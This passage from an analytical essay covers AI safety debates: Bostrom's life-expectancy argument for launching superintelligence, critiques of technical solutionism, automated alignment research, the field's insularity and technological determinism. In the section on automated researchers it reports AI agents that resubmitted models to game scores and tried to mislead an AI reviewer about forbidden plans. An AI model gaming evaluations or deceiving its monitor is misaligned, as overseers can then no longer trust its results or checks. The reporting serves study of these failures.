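People can worry that AI might kill everyone without believing in a future paradise. A one in ten chance of AI killing all eight billion people now alive would mean 800 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to act even for someone who has never thought about other galaxies. Bostrom accepted this in 2003, writing that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person on average, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. On that view, preventing extinction would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else. Existential risk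 ranks far above other causes only when the vast future is counted too.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and reaches conclusions that many safety researchers dislike. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone, and *L* the number of years that people could expect to live if it goes well. They can expect about 40 more years without it, so launching raises their life expectancy if:

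(1 − *x*) × *L* > 40

Bostrom's main value for *L* is 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old.

| Years of life expected after a successful launch | Risk of death below which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 40 (no improvement) | 0% |

The last row follows from the same formula. By this measure, someone who expects AI not to lengthen people's lives should accept no risk. Great hopes for AI are therefore a reason to hurry if only living people count, but a reason to be patient if all possible future people count too. The case for caution does not depend on expecting a utopia, and for people who care only about those now alive, it is stronger if they do not expect one.

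Life expectancy is an average, so it would rise from 40 years to 56 even if launching carried a 96% chance of killing everyone at once. In Bostrom's more detailed models, waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, and very long lives count for less. Most of these still favour launching within a few years, unless the danger is very high and safety research is slow. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before releasing it fully.

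The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, thinks his chances of reaching 65 depend on what companies like Anthropic do. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls it "abhorrent" to argue for speeding up AI in present circumstances, and accuses Bostrom and Amodei of doing so. Bostrom has said he would not argue that counting only living people is correct, and that he wanted to see what follows from one part of a more complicated ethics. He also agrees that people care about more than how many years they have left. A parent, for example, may turn down a good chance of living for centuries because it would endanger their children.

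## Technical solutions and reliance on engineers

People in AI safety who expect advanced AI to do great good usually think engineers must make it safe first. Critics call this reliance on engineers solutionism. Evgeny Morozov took the word from architecture and urban planning and popularized it in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. He argues that solutionists recast complicated social situations as neatly defined problems that the right algorithm can solve, and propose answers before asking whether they have identified the real problem.

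One of his examples is BinCam, a dustbin that British and German researchers built with a smartphone in its lid. The phone photographed the rubbish whenever someone closed the lid. Paid strangers checked the picture for things that belonged in the recycling, and the results went on Facebook, where households competed. The researchers treated waste as a problem of individual carelessness and left out the political disagreements over how much packaging manufacturers use and who should pay for recycling.

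In 1966 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recommended what he called technological fixes. If a dry region is short of water, officials can try to persuade everyone to use less, or engineers can build a desalination plant. Weinberg preferred the plant because building a machine is easier than changing the habits of millions of people. But he knew that the shortage was partly social, which solutionists usually overlook, and he admitted that such fixes are often incomplete and can create new problems.

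Many engineering problems involve no political disagreement. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, it swayed so much under the crowds that it closed two days later. Nobody had wanted it to sway, and engineers fixed the problem by fitting dampers to absorb the movement. The bridge reopened in 2002.

### The charge against alignment

Critics of AI safety say that alignment research replaces the political question of whose goals AI should serve with the technical question of how to make AI pursue the goals it is given. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal make a similar criticism of AI in general. They argue that markets often settle questions of value through prices, and that AI settles them through optimisation, where voters cannot examine them.

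If a city uses AI to allocate public housing, engineers can train the system to follow a scoring rule accurately and then call it aligned. But someone has to choose whether the rule favours large families or the people who have waited longest, and applicants may never learn that anyone made that choice.

Some safety researchers agree with much of this. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper asks who benefits from faith in technical solutions. He points out that the leading companies acknowledge catastrophic risks but describe them mainly as technical alignment problems. The solution they call for could also bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

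In July 2023, the journal Science published "AI safety on whose terms?", an editorial by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. It noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* summarises the editorial as an argument for "sociotechnical" safety, which studies an AI system together with the wider social systems it belongs to. For example, a sociotechnical researcher might test whether a model refuses to write a fraudulent email, as a technical researcher would, but would also ask who gains if the company releases the model early and who could stop it.

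At a workshop described by Stanford HAI (2024), Lazar called for deep technical work and an equally strong understanding of incentives and power.

Others objected to stretching the word "safety". *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Yudkowsky, who wants separate names for preventing extinction and making bank loans fair because they are different problems. He suspected that some people were broadening the term to end work on preventing extinction. Nelson replied that work on safe algorithms had been broad from the start, and that the British government had tried to narrow it. Yudkowsky has a point about names, but Lazar and Nelson's argument about power applies even to a field that works only on preventing extinction, because a company's incentives affect how carefully it tests a dangerous model.

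### What engineers can settle

The best reply to the charge is that part of alignment, keeping a powerful system under anyone's control, is a real technical problem. If a parliament voted on the goals AI should serve, someone would still have to build a system that pursued them, and nobody can yet do that reliably. A chatbot trained on users' ratings will tend to flatter them whether it belongs to a company, a government or a cooperative.

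Solving the alignment problem would not settle who should control AI. A perfectly obedient system would also obey a dictator, who would no longer need soldiers who might refuse to fire. Progress on alignment could therefore make the question of who controls AI more urgent.

Knowing how to build a safe system also doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) told fellow researchers that their problem was not purely technical, partly because safety is expensive. Keeping a person involved in a system's decisions, for example, will cost more and more. Safety is also a common good. A company that reduces the risk of extinction protects everyone but pays the full cost, so it has too little reason to spend enough.

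A harder objection is that engineers cannot always separate the two questions. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a paper on training models with human feedback, argues that people have to negotiate what counts as safe in each setting where they use a system. It borrows this approach from system safety, which looks at whole organisations as well as machines. A safe answer about drug doses, for instance, may be different for a nurse than for a teenager. But some requirements hardly vary, and a hospital and a school both need a system that stops when they tell it to.

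### Giving alignment research to AI

Anthropic wants AI to do part of this technical work. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that models already help to develop their successors, which raises the question of how alignment research can keep up. The plan looks like one of Weinberg's technological fixes, because giving researchers more help does not require people with competing interests to agree. Companies could also let safety research catch up by slowing down, but that would require such an agreement.

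In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the idea on ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. They tried to improve small models, with about two to seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then posted the result for the other agents to build on, and started again.

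The score measured how much of the gap to perfection a method had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, the *k*th root of the product of *k* results. A method that brought no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

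Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. These methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers offered ideas for seven of the ten alignment failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

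Anthropic's comparison of AI agents with human researchers favours the agents, partly because it sets their best methods against the researchers' average. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for six researchers, but the best AI method was only 20% better than the best human one. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their idea, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. However, an agent cost roughly $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company could afford many attempts by agents.

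In a further trial, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This setup is closer to what the companies need, since they hope to use today's models to align stronger ones.

Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. The agents made little effort to hide their cheating, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

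### Judging what is worth doing

Researchers also have to decide which projects to pursue, and no simple test can score those decisions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers had already scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

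The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Other researchers would have agreed an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten points in either direction, so even the best model may have been close to guessing. Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

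A larger study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), found a related weakness in AI research generally. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the scientific literature as of 2025. Their proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as the work human researchers published in 2026, but rarely used the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers in their chances of success.

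So far, AI is much better at alignment research once someone has decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let AI search for promising methods and then refine them. Some of those tests involve political choices. Their measure of social bias penalises a model if a person's demographic group determines what it writes. This is a sensible rule against stereotypes, but people disagree about when an adviser should take someone's background into account. They disagree much less about testing whether a model says things it knows to be false.

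A perfect score on TASTE would show only that a model shared the preferences of today's safety researchers. Baig and colleagues estimate that those researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Delegating their judgement to AI would therefore require deciding whose judgement to copy.

### Who chooses the problems

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP studied the culture of AI safety in a 2024 paper. They describe the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at how the community forms through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

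These activities reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, get career advice from the same movement, take a job at an AI company, and follow research on the forums that first persuaded her. Forecasts that AGI is near make such careers seem urgent, and the people who pursue them write papers that later forecasters read.

Money can expand a field's research, community projects and prizes at once. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for research, media and community projects before his company went bankrupt. One of its competitions offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed the fund's estimates about AI. The competition was unusually open to disagreement, though entrants still had to persuade the fund. Ahmed and colleagues did not examine other research communities in depth, and many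 of those also have forums, career advice and prizes.

Roytburg and Miller mapped joint papers in AI safety and AI ethics. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%, so AI ethics, the critics' own field, is nearly as closed.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking people in the two fields. They found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of these chains, and took this as a sign that exchange between the fields is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the fragility comes from the structure of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone else. Better evidence of a real divide is that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher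 were connected within five links, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

Researchers also have financial and personal ties that joint papers do not show. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. In the Bay Area, researchers often have close friends or partners at the AI companies whose models they study. Several researchers at METR, which tests those models, used to work for the companies.

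These ties make research faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that waiting three months for a conference to publish a paper is like waiting three years in other fields. The ties also reduce criticism from outsiders. According to Krueger, one reason safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding the usual academic venues is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

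Transformer also cites a paper comparing recent studies of "scheming" by AI models with ape language research from about 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped that apes could learn language read too much into the animals' behaviour. Researchers who already expect AI to deceive people could make the same mistake, and a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the scheming papers. This is a reason to have outsiders repeat the experiments, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

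Safety researchers disagree more than one might expect of such a close community. Many of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected. When asked about the field's mistakes, they often mentioned insularity.

### Efforts to include other people

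Part of this insularity was deliberate. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in the field feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to fear this, because Bostrom's book partly inspired the founding of OpenAI. But the insularity left most decisions to a small section of what Barbrook and Cameron called the virtual class. The content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour had almost no say.

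Some people in the field now want a wider audience. The Frame Fellowship trains people who make online videos to explain AI risk, and in February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute in Berkeley. The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a mass movement because he expects it to abandon the issue of extinction for causes such as child safety and stopping data centres. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will deal with AI anyway and will listen to whichever organised groups take part.

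Leicht may be right about what the public would choose. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI. Wider participation would change the field's priorities, so anyone convinced that extinction is the main danger has a reason to resist it. But the poll doesn't show that the public is wrong to worry first about jobs and surveillance, or that people would ignore extinction if someone explained the argument.

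AI companies have also asked the public about the rules their models follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The resulting rules shared about half their ideas with Anthropic's own, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on people with disabilities. Anthropic trained an experimental model on them and found it about as capable as one trained on the company's rules and less biased on a standard test. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights to the rules for Claude. In 2025 OpenAI ran a similar exercise with about 1,000 people from several countries and changed some of its rules.

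In both cases the company decided which suggestions to adopt, so participants could influence the outcome but not decide it. Stanford Ethics in Society asks how people could stay involved with a model's rules, as citizens do when they defend a constitution in court or challenge it through civil disobedience. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, suggested that companies first be more open about how they develop their models, so that people can see where to step in.

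### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do this, and in many cases should. According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

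Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. But Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, which the Axios report had cited, and Axios stood by its story.

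Wang, Altman and Amodei all said that people should stay in charge, but an AI that obeyed only one person would meet that condition. Amodei at least named a way to decide which people should be in charge when he mentioned democratic processes. His line between governing and completing a task is harder to draw in practice. If a city let one company's system drive every car, each trip would be only a task, but the system would also determine which streets got the traffic.

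The same problem arises inside AI companies. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026. Engineers can approve or reject each piece of code, but an engineer who approves thousands of lines a day may not notice every choice they contain.

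## Technological determinism and the claim that AGI is inevitable

The argument over who should control superintelligent AI takes for granted that somebody will build it. Many people in Silicon Valley think somebody will, whatever the rest of the world wants, and their critics call this belief technological determinism. People use the phrase for at least four different claims:

1. Technology shapes society. Cars, for example, let people live far from their work, and cities sprawled under very different governments.
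2. Technologies arrive in a fixed order, because each depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
3. Somebody will build AGI sooner or later, as long as civilisation and research continue.
4. Somebody will build AGI soon, whatever anyone does to prevent it.

Of the four claims, only the claim that AGI will come soon whatever people do would make opposition pointless. Someone could accept the other three and still campaign to delay AGI by fifty years.

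Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the research group that became GovAI, defended a moderate determinism in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). He complained that scholars mostly used the term to dismiss one another, and argued that determinists and their opponents could both be right at different scales. A historian studying one factory will see managers and workers choosing how to use a machine, while someone comparing continents over centuries will see that societies which refused useful weapons and machines tended to lose land and trade to those that adopted them. On this account, military and economic competition narrows people's choices, so they should have more freedom wherever competition is weak or rivals agree to limit it.

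In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly argued that the general form of an invention is inevitable once the groundwork exists, though its details are not. More than twenty people had made incandescent bulbs before Edison, for instance, and their bulbs differed in shape and filament. Kelly also looked at historical attempts to ban technologies and concluded that the attempts only delayed the technologies. Even so, he admired the Amish, who decide community by community which machines to accept.

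In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He called this the technological completion conjecture. It doesn't specify when these capabilities will arrive or in what order. Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that Bostrom also describes the common argument that cutting research funds is futile, but apparently rejects it.

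Taylor Dotson (2015) argues that people come to feel a technology is unavoidable partly because of their daily lives. Someone who cannot get to work without a car will struggle to imagine a town without cars, even though planners and voters made their own town depend on them.

### Mechanize and the tech tree

Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that wants to automate every job, has published an unusually full argument that AGI is inevitable. Its founders came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and provides data many safety researchers use. Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called one founder, Tamay Besiroglu, "a traitor" when he announced the company in 2025.

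In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. They conclude that a company can only speed up full automation or wait for someone else to start it.

Barnett and his co-founders describe technology as a tree in which each discovery opens up the next. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces this image to the 1980 board game Civilization and Sid Meier's 1991 computer game. Meier reportedly built his tree after only cursory research, intending to replace it with a real one later. Every player in the game follows the same tree because a designer drew it, so Barnett and his co-founders need evidence that history works this way too.

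Barnett and colleagues begin with inventors who reached the same idea at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the method that smelters still use to make aluminium. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design the same day. Barnett and colleagues think AI fits this pattern. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

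These cases show that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention. Without Bell, people would still have had telephones, and if Mechanize closed tomorrow, AI would hardly slow down. But Hall and Héroult drew on the same chemistry, both knew that cheap aluminium would be valuable, and nobody was trying to stop them. We cannot tell from their case what would have happened if every government had banned the work. Barnett and colleagues assume that if one company cannot prevent a technology, humanity cannot either.

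Inventions can also come late. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming saw in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Demand for such a drug was high, since about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time.

### What isolated civilisations had in common

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, tax officials, nobles and a standing army. Other civilisations separately developed metalworking, writing and the wheel. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which every society will find.

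Luke Drago disputes this in *Technocalvinism*. He co-founded Workshop Labs, a start-up that builds AI to assist workers, so he has a commercial interest in the argument too. He points out that people in Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts. The Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long and travelled it on foot. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that a wheelbarrow doesn't need one. The Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads, not to pull carts. That is less surprising than he suggests, because Inca roads crossed steep mountains and included long flights of steps.

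People in Mexico, then, came up with the same invention as people in Europe but used it quite differently. Technologies can also disappear. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and Drago notes that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

The comparison also relies on fewer independent cases than it seems to. Traders and armies carried ideas between Egypt, Mesopotamia and, more slowly, China, so some of their similarities come from borrowing. The clearest independent comparison is between the Americas and the rest of the world, and one comparison is not enough to establish a law of history.

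*Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong post by senyakk, partly defends Mechanize. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was less useful there because their script needed thousands of characters. Digital type now handles Chinese and Latin scripts easily. On this view, local conditions affect how long societies take to converge, but not whether they do. That may be right over several centuries, but that timescale is too long to help anyone deciding what to do about AI now.

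### Technologies that people held back

The most important premise for AGI is that nobody can refuse a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Barnett and colleagues cite governments that tried: Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

All three governments were trying to contain something that already existed and that a smuggler or programmer could copy. Preventing a first invention may be easier if it requires huge, visible facilities. Censorship also sometimes worked. Protestantism spread through much of northern Europe but stayed very weak in Spain and Italy, where the Inquisition supported the censors.

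Human cloning is the best-known case of restraint. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, and scientists in China later cloned monkeys by a similar method. Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a child. Many countries ban human cloning, although no binding worldwide treaty does. Barnett and colleagues concede that this looks like a real counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, since clones have to grow up first. That difference matters, because a company with AGI might profit within months. Cloning still shows that people can hold back a technology for a generation without a world government, at least when hardly anyone stands to gain from it quickly.

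Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Scientists' disapproval did not prevent the first edited babies, but it discouraged imitators for years. That disapproval may be weakening, since in 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with Sam Altman among its backers, raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

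The kind of restraint used in embryo research would work badly for AGI if the first dangerous system could cause a catastrophe. A scientist who breaks a rule about embryos harms a few children at most. However, violations would be easier to detect in AI, because companies train the most advanced systems in data centres that are hard to hide, while the scientist needs only a small laboratory.

Nuclear power is a technology that people limited after inventing it. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023, while France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues say nuclear power was easy to restrict because people could burn coal or gas instead. The restraint was also reversible, and technology companies have since agreed to buy electricity for their data centres from American reactors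 that had shut down.

Drago uses the example of energy to argue the opposite. Solar panels were once far too expensive to compete with coal, and governments subsidised them until they could. People can therefore create a substitute deliberately, an example of Bostrom's differential technological development. Drago hopes that specialised systems such as AlphaFold, together with tools that assist workers, could substitute for AGI in the same way. But a solar panel does the same job as a coal plant, and nobody knows whether a collection of narrower systems could do everything people want from AGI.

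Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare AGI with nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. But President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

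Governments could not prevent the first atomic bomb from being built during a world war, but they did much better at limiting how many other countries built one. Whether similar limits would be enough for AI depends on the danger. If one misaligned superintelligence could end human control, it would not be enough to limit the number of builders to nine, the number of countries that now have nuclear weapons. Such a limit would help a great deal if the main danger were terrorists using AI to design a virus.

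These cases don't show that people can prevent a technology forever, and no historical case could, because someone might still build it later.

### Whether anyone could prove it wrong

Drago twice accuses Mechanize of making a claim that no evidence could refute. If a society never adopted the wheel or the state, a determinist can say that it eventually would have. And if people don't pursue a technology that is possible, a determinist can say that its advantage cannot have been decisive.

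The charge is fair against the claim that every decisive technology eventually arrives, because that claim has no deadline. Barnett and colleagues respond to the case of cloning by saying that one generation is too short a test, but they do not say how long would be enough. Their description of a decisive advantage as quick, overwhelming, and economic or military is easier to defend, because anyone can apply it to a technology before knowing what happened to it.

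One could test technological determinism properly by choosing numbers in advance. For example, a determinist might predict that if a technology could raise a country's output by a tenth within ten years, somebody will develop it within twenty years of its becoming possible, even if the largest powers forbid it. A historian could then look for exceptions.

According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is strong evidence against the idea that large benefits always overcome caution, but weaker evidence against Mechanize's argument, because a vaccine would not have let one country overpower another.

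The claim that AGI will eventually arrive may be true even if it is unfalsifiable, but believing it is not a reason to build AGI sooner.

### From inevitable to desirable

Barnett and colleagues use an example about cleaning to extend their argument from AI in general to full automation. A company can give a cleaner a better vacuum, but the cleaner still has to be in the room. If it builds a robot that works alone, it can make a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms. They think the same reasoning applies to almost every job, so AI that replaces people will be more competitive than AI that assists them, and countries that refuse full automation will fall far behind.

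Drago replies that people who fear losing their jobs will pay for tools that keep them useful, and that companies selling to millions of individuals will improve their products faster. AI agents have become much more reliable since he wrote, which has made it harder to believe that assistants will stay ahead for long.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, raises an objection that does not depend on AI agents being weak. He observes that many companies still need software engineers even though AI now writes nearly all their code. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people do the work between tasks, which is hard to write down. That work could shrink too, but his evidence comes from the profession that AI has changed most.

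*Human agency at stake* accepts that full automation is inevitable but rejects Mechanize's conclusion. It argues that technology does not decide who owns the machines or who benefits from them, and that people should fight over that instead. Someone can therefore believe automation is inevitable without sharing Silicon Valley's politics.

Barnett and colleagues finish by arguing that full automation would be wonderful because it could bring medical cures and great wealth, and then invite software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago finds it odd to recruit people for something inevitable. He calls the outlook technocalvinism, after John Calvin, who taught that God had already decided who would be saved but still preached to convert people. The objection is hasty because Barnett and colleagues say people can affect the timing, and new engineers might bring automation sooner.

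Conceding that people can delay full automation leaves open whether they should. Its inevitability does not settle that question, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually is no defence for murder. Earlier in 2025, Matthew Barnett himself had estimated a roughly one in three chance that, within twenty years, wages would fall below what people need to survive. Mechanize expects governments to share out the wealth, and a country that needed time to arrange this would have good reason to want a delay.

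Believing that AI is inevitable can comfort the people building it. In *There Is Only One Technology*, Miessler (2026) writes that AI became inevitable when someone first tied a chipped stone to a stick, and that he likes this idea because it removes "the guilt and blame".

### Strong and weak believers

Belief in inevitability is also part of the history of AI safety. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists are certain this change will happen, while weak ones only think it likely.

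Vernor Vinge, the novelist whose work introduced Yudkowsky to the subject, was a strong technological determinist. In 1983 he wrote that people could be more certain that superhuman intelligence was coming than about how it would arrive. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he named three causes: accelerating technology, Good's intelligence explosion, and people's desire to get ahead of one another. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote. He argued that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Mechanize's claim about decisive advantages closely resembles this argument.

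Fisher and Severini class Bostrom as a weak transformationalist. His 2009 forecast depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible, and he thought both likely but not certain. Fisher and Severini suspect that stronger beliefs nonetheless affected the expert surveys he used in *Superintelligence*. Only 31% of the people contacted replied, and about 68% of those who did came from conferences that the survey's own organisers had run. People who attend a conference on AGI probably expect AGI, which is a good reason to distrust the surveys' dates for its arrival. But even a biased forecaster can predict when AGI will arrive without claiming that nobody could stop it.

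According to Fisher and Severini, a strong transformationalist has to be certain that machines can be intelligent, that long historical trends will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They cite economists who found that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so each new idea takes more work than the last. Progress in AI since they wrote has made it much easier to believe that AGI is near. But no test of an AI system's abilities can show that AGI would arrive despite a determined effort to prevent it.

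Fisher and Severini also warn that the belief can be self-fulfilling. If companies and governments are sure that AGI is coming, each will want to have it first, and together they may bring it about. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the same effect using the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing rush to withdraw their money, which causes it to fail.

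### Why safety researchers rarely tried to slow AI

Grace works on AI risk at AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. In December 2022 she described how her colleagues had dismissed slowing AI down. They were willing to try to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, but thought persuading people not to build a dangerous one was hopelessly ambitious. Grace asked why they held the two plans to such different standards.

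She collected their reasons. Some thought that slowing American research would give the lead to less careful countries. Others said that delay would only postpone everyone's death by a few years. That year, Yudkowsky had written that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world about a year later. He thought agreement among the leading developers could delay the danger, but only a complete halt to hardware and software progress everywhere would remove it.

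Grace suspected less respectable motives as well. Some of her colleagues hoped AI would let them live for centuries, and a delay might mean dying just before it did. Some hated to look like Luddites. Many had friends who built AI, and worried that campaigning against it would betray them. This last worry is good evidence that Silicon Valley affected AI safety, because people elsewhere who knew no AI developers would have had less to lose. The worry influenced what researchers were willing to propose rather than whether they thought AI was dangerous.

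Grace answered that restraint is ordinary. Her list of technologies that people have slowed down includes fracking, geoengineering and new recreational drugs, as well as cloning and nuclear power. She also argued that coordination does not always require a treaty. The whole world manages not to eat sand, she wrote, simply because people know that eating it would be bad for them. She suggested that if AI would probably kill its makers too, spreading that information might be enough to stop them from building it.

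The comparison with sand works only if AI developers believe the danger is that great, and most of them evidently do not. Grace's argument about time is stronger. A one-year delay gives humanity eight billion more person-years to study the problem, change governments or change its mind. She also noticed that people who could not imagine stopping AI forever tended to treat any shorter delay as worthless. She was unsure whether any particular plan would help, but guessed that some probably would. She thanked several people for discussing the subject, including Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize.

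### Forecasts that depend on what people do

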